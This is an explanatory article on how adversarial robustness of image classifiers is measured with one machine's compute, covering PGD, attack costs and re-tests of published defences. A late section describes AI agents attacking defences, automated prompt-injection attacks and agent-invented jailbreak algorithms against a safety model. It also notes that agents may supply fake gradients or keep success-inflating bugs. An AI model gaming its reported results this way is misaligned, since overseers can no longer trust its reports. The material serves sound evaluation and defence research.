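# What adversarial robustness results from a single machine can and cannot establish

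## What a robustness claim says and what testing it costs

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers. In a typical failure, a program changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier puts the photograph in the wrong class. An input built this way is called an adversarial example. The same problem arises for malware detectors, spam filters and language models, though the changes are to other kinds of input.

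Finding such inputs can take a great deal of computation, so the results depend partly on the researcher's hardware. A single-machine study runs on one computer with one or a few consumer or workstation graphics cards. Its author can download a published model, attack it and report how often it failed, but it is hard to tell whether that failure rate reflects the model or only how long the author could search.

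### The threat model and the worst case

A claim that a model is robust has no definite meaning until it specifies what the model is robust to. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a proposed defence is either impossible or trivially easy to falsify.

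The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). For a malware detector, only one kind of error may matter, since an attacker gains by passing malware off as harmless and gains little from the reverse. Evaluations usually follow a convention from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. In a white-box evaluation, the attacker also has the model's weights and can therefore compute gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in each pixel. In a black-box evaluation, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, or knows even less.

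For images, the attacker's capability is usually defined by a perturbation bound, ε, which limits how much each pixel value may change. If δ is the change to the image, the common rule is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The public leaderboard RobustBench sets ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 images in ten classes, and at 4/255 for the much larger ImageNet. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight brightness levels in either direction. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers rarely work under such a rule. They defend it as a well-defined starting point because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic rules. Passing under it does not show that a model would also pass under those rules.

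Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. For N test images with correct labels y, and with c(x) for the class that the model predicts:

$$R_\varepsilon=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[c(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the minimum is 0 if any permitted change produces an error. Attack papers tend to prefer attack success rate, which is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack succeeds. This rate depends on which inputs are counted as attempts. Suppose a model classifies 90% of images correctly when they are clean and 60% under attack. The attack succeeded on a third of the images the model had originally classified correctly, but some papers also count the original mistakes and would report 40%.

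Robustness is hard to measure because it is a minimum. Ordinary accuracy is an average, so a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand inputs estimates it well, but random sampling is unlikely to find a worst case. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, and a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Exhaustive checking is also infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and each can take about 17 settings within eight levels of the original, which makes roughly 10^3780 permitted versions of one picture.

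### How projected gradient descent searches

Since nobody can try everything, researchers search. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, write as

$$\delta^{(i+1)}=\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{B}}\Big(\delta^{(i)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X\mathcal{L}(f(X+\delta^{(i)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

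Here X is the image, y its correct label and δ^(i) the change to the image after i steps. The model f turns the altered image into a set of class probabilities, and the loss L grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct class. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, but the attack keeps them fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which each pixel should move to raise the loss, and "sign" keeps only that direction, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the step size α. The projection P then returns the result to the permitted region B, which here means clipping any pixel change larger than ε back to ε.

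The search can start from the unaltered image or from a random point inside the permitted region. Running it again from another random point is called a restart. The attack's compute budget includes its steps and restarts.

The step budget hardly matters against a model with no defence. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, with ε at 4/255 and a step size of a quarter of that, and the median image needed three steps. Against defended models, PGD still breaks most of the images it can break early, but some take thousands of steps, and the researcher cannot tell beforehand which ones.

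### Why success and failure carry different weight

A successful search proves that the model is not robust on that image. The proof holds however long the search took, because anyone can check that the altered image is within the perturbation bound and that the model misclassifies it. A failed search is less conclusive, because either no adversarial example exists within the bound or the attack missed one. The images that survive an attack therefore include all the robust ones and possibly others, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

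A certificate, which is a proof or a statistical guarantee that no permitted change alters the prediction on a given input, works from the other side. For the same test images and the same threat model,

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

If a model still classifies 6,000 of 10,000 images correctly under attack, and a proof guarantees 4,000 of them, its true robust accuracy on this set is between 40% and 60%. Further attacks can only lower the upper bound.

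*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, AAAI-25) reports the average work per image for several attacks on the same defended CIFAR-10 classifier. The work is counted in forward passes, which run the image through the network to get a prediction, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. The first four attacks in the table make up AutoAttack, the standard ensemble that RobustBench uses. Two are PGD variants that set their own step size (APGD), one looks for the smallest change that causes an error (FAB), and one is a random search without gradients (Square). The last row is the paper's own method, Constraint Relaxation (CR), which lets the change exceed ε for part of the search and then clips it back.

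| Attack | Robust accuracy measured (%) | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 74.05 | 3,873 | 0 |
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 70.36 | 378 | 378 |
| FAB | 68.26 | 1,299 | 639 |
| APGD, alternative loss (DLR) | 67.78 | 649 | 642 |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 67.73 | 5,344 | 1,322 |
| CR | 67.55 | 104 | 62 |

Every row gives a valid upper bound on the same quantity. A researcher who stopped after the second row would have counted 281 more images as robust than the last row allows. More computation does not always give a tighter bound. Square used more forward passes than any other single attack but gave the loosest bound.

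Pan and colleagues also reran AutoAttack with 100 different random seeds on the 18 images that CR broke and AutoAttack did not. It failed every time on ten of them. More compute of the same kind would probably not have broken those ten images, but a different search did. So even when an attack has converged, meaning that a larger budget no longer raises its success rate, the model may not be robust.

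### The cost of a search

The work in a gradient attack is a product of four numbers:

$$\text{passes}=\text{inputs}\times\text{restarts}\times\text{steps}\times\text{random draws}$$

Each pass here is one forward and one backward computation. The last factor is 1 for an ordinary model and larger for a random defence, such as one that adds fresh noise to every image before classifying it. A gradient from one noisy copy may point the wrong way, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT).

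An attack on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, with 10 restarts of 1,000 steps each, requires 10^8 passes. At an assumed 5,000 passes a second, this takes 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours, so a single machine can run it overnight. If the defence is random and each step averages over 100 draws, the same attack takes about 23 days.

The product is an upper limit, because an efficient program skips images that the model already gets wrong and stops work on an image once the attack succeeds. (Doldo and colleagues found that the standard PGD implementations in three popular software libraries do not stop when the attack succeeds.) Testing a more robust model takes more computation and comes close to the limit, because the attack runs to the end on every image where it fails. Pan and colleagues found that AutoAttack needed an average of 5,810 forward passes per image on the most robust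 CIFAR-10 model and 4,641 on one that scored 14 points lower.

The assumed rate of 5,000 passes a second is the least reliable part of the estimate, because it fits a small network. Pan and colleagues report that AutoAttack took about 114.6 hours and 177.0 hours on a single Nvidia V100, an older data-centre card, for the two CIFAR-10 models that then headed RobustBench. The shorter time is for a model from a 2024 scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, and the longer is for one from Amini and colleagues' 2024 work on a method called MeanSparse. These are extreme cases that don't represent AutoAttack in general, but they allow a check on speed. Combining the 114.6 hours with the pass counts for Bartoldson's model gives roughly 70 to 90 forward-backward passes a second, depending on how much more computation a backward pass is assumed to need than a forward one. At that rate, the 5.6-hour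 example would take about two weeks, and the version with 100 random draws about four years.

The obvious way to reduce the computation in a PGD attack is to run fewer steps, but this makes the attack substantially weaker, as Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) note in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*. They estimate that the usual 20 to 100 steps take roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the images. They propose keeping the steps and saving work within each one by reusing the output of any layer whose input has barely changed since the previous step.

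Doldo and colleagues found a way to shorten PGD without changing its result. With a fixed step size, PGD often ends up cycling through the same few points on the edge of the permitted region. Once it returns to a point it has already visited, it will compute the same gradient and repeat the same path, so the program can stop there with the same answer as the full run. This removed up to 96% of the computation, depending on the model. The method only works for deterministic models, because a random defence can return a different gradient at the same point, so it doesn't help with the 23-day case.

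CR's reported savings are larger. Across 105 models, it used on average 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack, and it gave a lower robust accuracy on 95 of them. If running time fell in line with the pass counts, the 114.6-hour evaluation would take three or four hours. Someone with one graphics card could then test a model repeatedly while improving the attack, instead of only once. The ten exceptions are a reason to use CR alongside AutoAttack, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may complement the older method more than replace it.

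### Evaluation compared with training

Testing a model's robustness can take more compute than training the model, although testing its ordinary accuracy takes much less.

ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so running PGD on them with 1,000 steps and no restarts takes 5×10^7 passes. One training epoch takes one pass for each of the roughly 1.28 million training images, so the evaluation equals about 39 epochs. Doldo and colleagues give the figure as 100 epochs, which this arithmetic does not support. Even using ImageNet's separate test set of 100,000 images would only raise it to 78. Measured by time instead of passes, the figure would be lower still, because training has to compute gradients for all the weights and an attack needs them only for the image. Their broader point still holds, since 39 epochs is a large part of a training run.

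On CIFAR-10 the comparison is more lopsided. The training set has 50,000 images, so the 10^8 passes of the worked example equal 2,000 epochs of ordinary training. The gap is smaller for adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images generated during training. Hou and colleagues estimate that the standard version, with ten PGD steps per image, takes about ten times as much computation as normal training, so the same test equals about 200 epochs of adversarial training. A researcher who has just managed to train a defended model on one GPU may need as long again to test it properly, and will be tempted to test less.

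### What one machine offers in late 2026

The table lists Nvidia's current consumer cards. Memory sizes come from the comparison in PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090*. The throughput column shows the theoretical peak for 32-bit arithmetic, calculated from the core counts and boost clocks in that comparison at two operations per core per cycle. Real attacks will run below this peak. Prices are from TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 graphics card deals* (2026), except the RTX 5070 Ti's, which was a one-day offer in Tom's Hardware's *Grab this $1199 Asus Prime RTX 5070 Ti* (2026).

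| Card | Memory | Peak 32-bit throughput (trillion operations a second) | US price, late November 2026 (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 105 | 6,500 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 56 | 2,250 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | 44 | 1,199 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | 31 | 900 |

The far larger numbers in advertising are of little use for this purpose. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 3,352 "AI TOPS" for the top card, but that rating assumes four-bit arithmetic, and attacks on image classifiers normally compute gradients in 16 or 32 bits.

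These prices will soon be out of date. The RTX 5090 launched in January 2025 at 1,999 dollars, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090*. By October 2026 the US price had reached 9,400 dollars, mainly because of a shortage of memory chips, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026), which takes the figure from TechSpot's monthly survey. The price then fell by almost a third in a month. In Germany, Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) recorded drops of up to 19% within two weeks. Many people who do this work at home will own an older card. The RTX 3060 is still the most common card among users of the gaming platform Steam, according to TechRadar.

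Memory and speed limit a study in different ways, and a buyer can trade one for the other. TechRadar lists an RTX 5060 Ti with 16 GB for 830 dollars, which costs less than the faster RTX 5070 with 12 GB.

Memory limits which models a researcher can attack, because a white-box attack needs both the weights and the intermediate results of the forward pass on the card. CIFAR-10 classifiers usually fit easily. The network in the table of attacks above has about 36 million weights, or some 0.15 GB, and a researcher can split a batch of images that is too large without changing the result, because the attack treats each image separately. Language models need much more memory. One with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at 16 bits each, which nearly fills a 16 GB card before the attack begins. One with 70 billion takes 35 GB even when compressed to four bits per weight, and does not fit on an RTX 5090.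 Moving part of the model to the computer's main memory can get around the limit, but the attack then runs so slowly that time becomes the constraint.

Too little time weakens the result but doesn't restrict the choice of model. An RTX 5070 can reach the same upper bound on robust accuracy as an RTX 5090 by running the same attack on the same model for perhaps three times as long. Stopping the attack early gives a measured robust accuracy equal to or higher than a longer run would. A researcher who is short of memory more often has to pick a smaller model, and the result may then be sound but applies only to that model.

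## Successful attacks and what they prove

An adversarial example is conclusive evidence that a model fails on that input, however little computation went into finding it. Checking one takes a single forward pass, so confirming attacks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 10,000 passes, or about two seconds at the speed assumed earlier for a small network. By comparison, the search in the worked example took 10^8 forward and backward passes.

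Each adversarial example proves only that the model isn't robust on one image. Published robustness claims are usually percentages, so refuting one requires breaking enough images to show that the percentage is too high. A small sample is enough when the gap is wide. If a paper claims 70% robust accuracy and the model correctly classifies only 10 of 100 randomly chosen images under attack, sampling error (about ten points at worst) cannot explain the difference. Showing that the true figure is 66% instead of 70% would take a thousand images or more.

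### Conditions for a valid attack

To refute a robustness claim, an altered image has to stay within the threat model stated for the defence. This usually means respecting the perturbation bound and using only possible pixel values. The attacker's goal also has to match the claim. An untargeted attack is easier than a targeted one, so it does not refute a claim that covers only targeted attacks.

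The finished image must also cause an error in the complete defence, using the published weights and with any pre-processing or detector switched on. While searching for that image, the attacker may use any stand-in for the defence, such as a copy of the model without its noise or with a smooth replacement for a step that has no gradient.

A single error does not prove that an attack on a randomised defence works, because the error may be luck. Suppose the defence classifies a clean image correctly on 90% of its draws. An attacker who submits the unaltered image 20 times and counts any error as a success has an 88% chance of "breaking" it. A fair test fixes the altered image first, then measures how often the defence misclassifies it on fresh draws.

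The code that checks whether an attack succeeded should be separate from the attack code. Most attack programs count their own successes, so a bug in the program can make the count wrong. A separate script can load the original images from the dataset and the altered images from disk, measure the largest pixel difference between them, and run the defence on the altered images. Saving the altered images in an ordinary format first is also useful, because rounding to whole brightness levels can undo a marginal success.

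### Adversarial logit pairing

An early case shows how little computation a refutation can take. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed an addition to adversarial training. A classifier's logits are the raw scores it gives to each class before it converts them to probabilities. In ordinary adversarial training, the model learns to give an image x and its attacked version x̃ the same label. Kannan and colleagues added a penalty on the difference between the two sets of logits:

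$$J+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x_i)-f(\tilde{x}_i)\big\|^2$$

J is the adversarial training loss on a batch of m images, f gives the logits, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The model was meant to learn to treat x̃ as a version of x in particular, not just as another member of the same class.

The researchers, then at Google Brain, trained on ImageNet at what they called "unprecedented scale". They used 53 workers with one Nvidia P100 card each for about six days. A single P100 would have needed about 318 days.

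Kannan and colleagues reported that, with ε at 16/255, the model correctly classified 27.9% of the ImageNet validation images under the worst of eight white-box attacks. Adversarial training without the penalty gave 3.9%, and the best earlier defence gave 1.5%. All the attacks were targeted and took at most ten steps of no more than 2/255 each. A pixel could therefore move by at most 20/255 in total, which is enough to reach the edge of the permitted region from its original value but not to cross from one edge to the other.

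In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, three MIT researchers, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), re-tested the ImageNet models that Kannan and colleagues had released. They began with the evaluation code that came with the models. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered the accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged, with the same 16/255 bound and random target classes. Under this attack, the model classified 0.6% of the images correctly, and the attack produced the target class on 98.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

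An attack that takes a thousand steps on each of a thousand images requires a million passes, fewer than one ordinary training epoch on ImageNet. One graphics card could run it in hours, whereas the original training took 318 card-days.

Engstrom and colleagues also looked at why short attacks had failed. They plotted the loss around individual test images and found that the defence sometimes made the loss surface near the image lower and bumpier. PGD needed more steps than on an undefended network. At 16/255 it still reduced both networks' accuracy to roughly zero, so the defence had slowed the attack without making the model more robust.

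Strictly, the 0.6% applies only to the released models. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence but said the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released and outsiders therefore could not attack. Even so, there is little reason left to believe the 27.9%, because it rested on attacks of at most ten steps, and even 20 steps had been far too few on the released models.

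The other limit is that Engstrom and colleagues did not attack the models Kannan and colleagues trained on two smaller datasets. Kannan and colleagues had reported that accuracy under attack rose from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The attack does not refute those gains, and a later study by Mosbach and colleagues left open the possibility that logit pairing gives some real robustness on smaller datasets. This doesn't confirm the original numbers, though, and the SVHN figure also came from a ten-step attack.

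### How "Ensemble everything everywhere" works

A more recent dispute shows how an attack can go wrong. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a defence that does not need adversarial training. The defence draws on human vision, in which the eye makes constant small movements and sees an object at many levels of sharpness.

The defence turns each 32×32 image into four versions that are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. It adds random noise, shifts each version by up to three pixels, and slightly changes the contrast and colour. After scaling the four versions back to full size, it stacks them into one input with 12 colour channels instead of three. The classifier, usually a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet, learns to classify the whole stack.

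The second part uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier on the output of each layer and found that an attack on the final layer mostly leaves the earlier layers unaffected. When an attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, the classifiers on the middle layers still classify it as a dog. Combining the layers' predictions should therefore make attacks harder, because an attack has to change many layers at once.

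A plain average would not achieve this, since one layer with an extreme score could outweigh all the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead used a rule they named CrossMax. Let Z be the logit that layer n gives to class c. The rule computes

$$\hat Z_{n,c}=Z_{n,c}-\max_{c'}Z_{n,c'}\qquad\quad \tilde Z_{n,c}=\hat Z_{n,c}-\max_{n'}\hat Z_{n',c}$$

and scores each class by the third-highest value of Z̃ across the layers. The first subtraction gives every layer a top score of zero, so no layer gains influence from large numbers. After the second, the most favourable layer for each class also sits at zero. The highest value is then the same for every class and useless for choosing between them, but the third-highest is still informative, and a class needs support from several layers to win.

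The strongest version combined three such networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested it at ε = 8/255 with the variant of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences.

| Dataset | Test images | Robust accuracy without adversarial training (%) | With light adversarial training (%) | Best model on RobustBench at the time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 71.88 | 78.13 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 | 48.16 | 51.28 | 42.67 |

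CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images in 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, the 71.88% means that 92 of 128 images survived.

As a second kind of evidence, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that attacks on their classifier changed the picture in ways a person could recognise as the target class, whereas attacks on most classifiers look like random noise. They took this as a sign that the network had learned something closer to human vision. They also considered whether their rule, CrossMax, might be hiding useful gradients from the attack. From an experiment with different versions of the rule, they concluded that it was "very likely not accidentally masking gradients".

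### The re-test and the broken bound

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, came to the opposite conclusion. Gradient masking means that a defence's gradients mislead the attack although adversarial inputs still exist. There is reason to expect masking in this design, because each gradient depends on one random draw of noise and shifts. Each class's score also depends mainly on whichever layer ranks third, and a small change to the image can change which layer that is, and so change the gradient's direction.

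Zhang and colleagues used more computation at each step, averaging the gradient over as many as 100 random draws, and ran up to 400 steps. On 100 CIFAR-10 test images, robust accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 10.9% under the best combination of their own attacks. Sampling error on 100 images is far too small to explain a 51-point difference.

$$100\ \text{images}\times400\ \text{steps}\times100\ \text{draws}=4{,}000{,}000\ \text{passes}$$

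The 400-step attack takes 12 to 16 hours even at 70 to 90 passes a second, the speed worked out earlier for one of the largest CIFAR-10 classifiers. One of their attacks, a variant of APGD, ran for 1,000 steps. With 100 draws a step, it would need ten million passes and take about a day and a half. Either attack could run on one graphics card because the test set is small. Running the 400-step attack on all 10,000 test images would take a hundred times as long.

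These are the corrected numbers. The first version of the report, from November 2024, wrongly put the robust accuracy close to zero. Writing as an independent researcher, Fort (2025) describes how he found the mistake in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. He tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of the change to each image, and got different results. He then read the attackers' code in their private repository.

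The attack worked in up to 20 rounds, each of which ran PGD and passed its altered image on to the next. Within a round, the code correctly clipped the change to 8/255. But it measured the change from the image at the start of that round, and from the second round on that image was already an altered one. With x₀ as the original image and x_n as the image after n rounds, the code enforced only

$$\|x_n-x_{n-1}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad\text{which allows}\quad\|x_n-x_0\|_\infty\le n\,\varepsilon$$

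When Fort ran the code, the largest change to any pixel after each of the first four rounds was about 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 brightness levels. After 20 rounds it could reach 160 out of 255. A change that large can turn a mid-grey pixel completely black or white, so the limit hardly restricts the attacker. One image Fort reproduces has a change of 83 levels, and the damage is obvious.

Jie Zhang, the first author, agreed with Fort's assessment by email on 10 December 2024. Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later. The team made this error even though Tramèr and his co-author Nicholas Carlini had each helped write well-known papers that broke ten or more defences. The PGD function looked correct on its own because the mistake was in what the surrounding loop passed to it.

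The bug also reversed the usual direction of error. A weak attack can overestimate robust accuracy, but its result is still a valid upper bound. An attack that exceeds the perturbation limit counts successes on images that the threat model excludes, so its result can fall below the true robust accuracy and is not a reliable bound in either direction.

Zhang and colleagues repaired the attack and added a separate script that checks the adversarial examples. Comparing each altered image with its original takes one subtraction per pixel and does not need a graphics card. If they had run such a check in November, they would have found the problem immediately.

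### What each side can still claim

The corrected report still concludes that the defence is not robust. Fort maintains that the defence has "non-trivial" robustness and that the tested models were weak examples. Zhang and colleagues had trained those models with the released code, which Fort describes as a quick demonstration notebook. He ran his own attack, within the 8/255 bound, on a version with classifiers at all 54 layers of a ResNet152 and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100.

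The objection about the models is partly fair. As with logit pairing, the attackers did not test the exact models behind the headline numbers, and a result on one set of weights does not automatically transfer to another. But the models in the re-test do not look like poor copies. They scored 61.8% under AutoAttack, which is higher than the 53.1% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had published for a single ResNet152 of this type and ten points lower than their result for a combination of three. The copies scored about as well as the originals under AutoAttack, but their scores were wrong by about 50 points, so the originals' scores are unlikely to be accurate.

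Fort's own figure doesn't prove his case, because it is only an upper bound and appears to be well below the 48% that the original paper claimed for CIFAR-100. Fort concedes that the defence is somewhat vulnerable to properly bounded attacks.

Fort also questions what should count as a success. The threat model assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what a person sees. In a November 2024 lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, he showed the audience two images from successful attacks. One had changed the model's answer from house to road, and the other from sea to mountain. Given a short list of classes, most people chose the model's new answer. If such images are common, the standard measure penalises a model for errors that people also make.

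Two chosen images and a short list of answers are weak evidence for this. A proper test would show people a random sample of successful attacks along with unaltered images, without telling them which were which. Until someone runs that test, the size of the effect is unknown. The argument also does not overturn the refutation, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan made their claim under the standard threat model and compared their results with RobustBench scores that use the same rule. If the argument is right, it is a reason to change the rule for every model on the leaderboard.

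### Agents that attack published defences

Both re-tests needed people who could read a defence, guess where its evaluation had failed and write a suitable attack. Researchers have begun to hand this work to agents, which are language models that write code, run it and revise it after reading the output. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 75 image defences that measures how well agents do this work. For each defence, the agent gets the source code, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

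Of the 75 defences, 51 are real research code from 46 papers, and 24 come from a teaching course that presents known defences in short, clean programs. The best agent on the teaching code ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and broke 75% of the defences. The best agent on the real code ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of 51, or 21%.

Carlini and colleagues split the attack into four stages to see where the agents failed. An agent first has to get the defence to classify an image, then make every part of the defence differentiable so that a gradient can flow back to the pixels. Next it tries a single step along the gradient, and finally PGD. The table shows for how many of the 51 real defences each model completed each stage.

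| Model | Classifies an image | Differentiable | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 |

Most of the failures happened before any real attack began. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to get 20 of the 51 defences to classify an image in the required form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Later failures had more to do with understanding. In one case the agent could not differentiate part of a defence and supplied a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. When a defence's gradients were misleading, the agents never found the right fix.

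"Ensemble everything everywhere" is one of the benchmark's 51 defenses. The best agent result lowered its accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%. The agent did worse than AutoAttack, a standard tool, which alone had lowered the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' models to 61.8%. The benchmark may use a different implementation, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap between the agent's result and the 10.9% that human experts reached is very large.

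The benchmark may understate the agents' ability. Its 51 defences include several kinds of adversarial training, and some of those models may keep more than half of their accuracy under any permitted change, in which case even a perfect attacker would score less than 100%. Carlini and colleagues also warn that beating a defence in the benchmark does not definitively break the published one, because they sometimes used simplified versions or poor settings.

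Scores rose quickly. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and that a combination of agents broke 37%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had broken only 13%. On the teaching code, Opus 4 scored 79% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75%, so practice problems were a poor guide to real attacks. These results date from mid-2025, and several generations of stronger models have appeared since, so current agents can probably break more.

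By 2026 the same approach had spread to language models. *AutoDojo* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Its attacker is a language model that starts from known attacks and rewrites them, told only whether the last attempt worked. Tests of ten defences on five models showed that fixed collections of attacks often make a defence look better than it is.

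*Claudini* (2026) describes a more ambitious system, in which an agent invents new attack algorithms and adds each one to a pool it can build on. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety model, the preprint reports a success rate of up to 80% on one set of harmful requests, compared with at most 50% for existing methods. The abstract of the conference version, by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, gives 40%, compared with at most 10%. The success rates differ greatly, but both versions report a lead of at least 30 percentage points over existing methods. The preprint proposes making automated attacks of this kind the minimum test for any new defence.

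An automated attack that fails is much less informative than one that succeeds. *APEX* (2026), a paper on protecting language-model agents, reports that AutoDojo hardly improved on the original attacks when tried with one task model. The researchers left this result out of their robustness tests because the attack had put little extra pressure on the defence.

### Whether time or compute is scarcer

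For image classifiers of ordinary size, researchers' time is now scarcer than compute. The decisive change in the logit pairing re-test was using more steps, and the attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" can be run overnight on one graphics card. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of an agent's attempt at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, and used a machine with one graphics card and 16 GB of memory. Their reported running time of 24 to 56 hours could refer to each defence or to the whole benchmark. The whole benchmark is more plausible, because 75 defences at 24 hours each would take 75 days per model. That would mean roughly 20 to 45 minutes per defence.

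Human effort, by contrast, went into getting old code to run. When Carlini and colleagues assembled the benchmark, they narrowed their search to 211 papers with published defence code. They could reproduce only 46, and most of the others still did not work after a few hours of manual effort, usually because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. A researcher at home faces the same obstacles before starting an attack, and a faster graphics card does not help with them.

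Compute is still the tighter limit in some cases. Attacking a random defence on the full test set takes weeks on one card, and a white-box attack on a 20-billion-weight language model needs 40 GB for the weights alone at 16 bits each, more than any current Nvidia consumer card holds. Agents also use more compute as they improve, because each new idea requires another run.

An independent check matters more when an agent develops the attack, because an agent working to raise the success rate may keep any change that raises it, including a bug like the one in the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere". In *AutoAdvExBench*, the agent submits finished images, which can be scored without its code. A researcher with one machine can do the same by keeping the original images, the defence and the checking script where the agent cannot edit them.

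## Failed attacks and when they support a claim of robustness

An attack that misses an existing adversarial example has usually either stopped too early or been misdirected by gradient masking. More steps or restarts would have found the example if the attack stopped too early, but a longer run of the same attack may still find nothing if the gradients are masked. The difference matters to someone with one graphics card, who has too little compute for long runs that have no chance of working.

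### Steps and the doubling test

To check whether an attack stopped too early, researchers usually plot its success rate against the number of steps. They attack a small sample of images and record the step at which the model first misclassifies each one. With fixed-step PGD, one long run gives the whole curve, but APGD's step sizes depend on the total number of steps, so each length needs its own run. The curve should rise steeply and then level off. If it is still rising at the last step, the attack has not converged.

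Carlini and colleagues suggest checking whether an attack has run for enough steps by doubling the number and seeing whether it succeeds on more images. They expect gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and steps of one brightness level, to level off within 100 or 1,000 steps. Attacks without gradients often need more than 100,000 queries, and one defence took a million steps of gradient descent to evaluate. A slow graphics card doesn't justify stopping at 100 steps, because hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

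The doubling test takes little compute because it continues the attack only on images that survived. Suppose 120 of 200 sampled images survive 1,000 steps. Another 1,000 steps on each takes 120,000 passes, or 24 seconds at 5,000 a second. If none of them breaks, the attack has probably levelled off, but the true break rate among surviving images could still be as high as 2.5% (at 95% confidence), which would lower robust accuracy by 1.5 points.

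### Restarts

A flat curve of accuracy against attack steps shows that longer runs from the same starting points no longer help the attack, but other starting points still may. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a classifier on a shrunken version of ImageNet and then for five more epochs on CIFAR-10. It classified 57.4% of the test images correctly under a 20-step attack with ε at 8/255 and 57.2% with 100 steps, so the attack seemed to have converged. Marius Mosbach of Saarland University ran the 100-step attack with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 of the test images, and robust accuracy fell to 52.9%.

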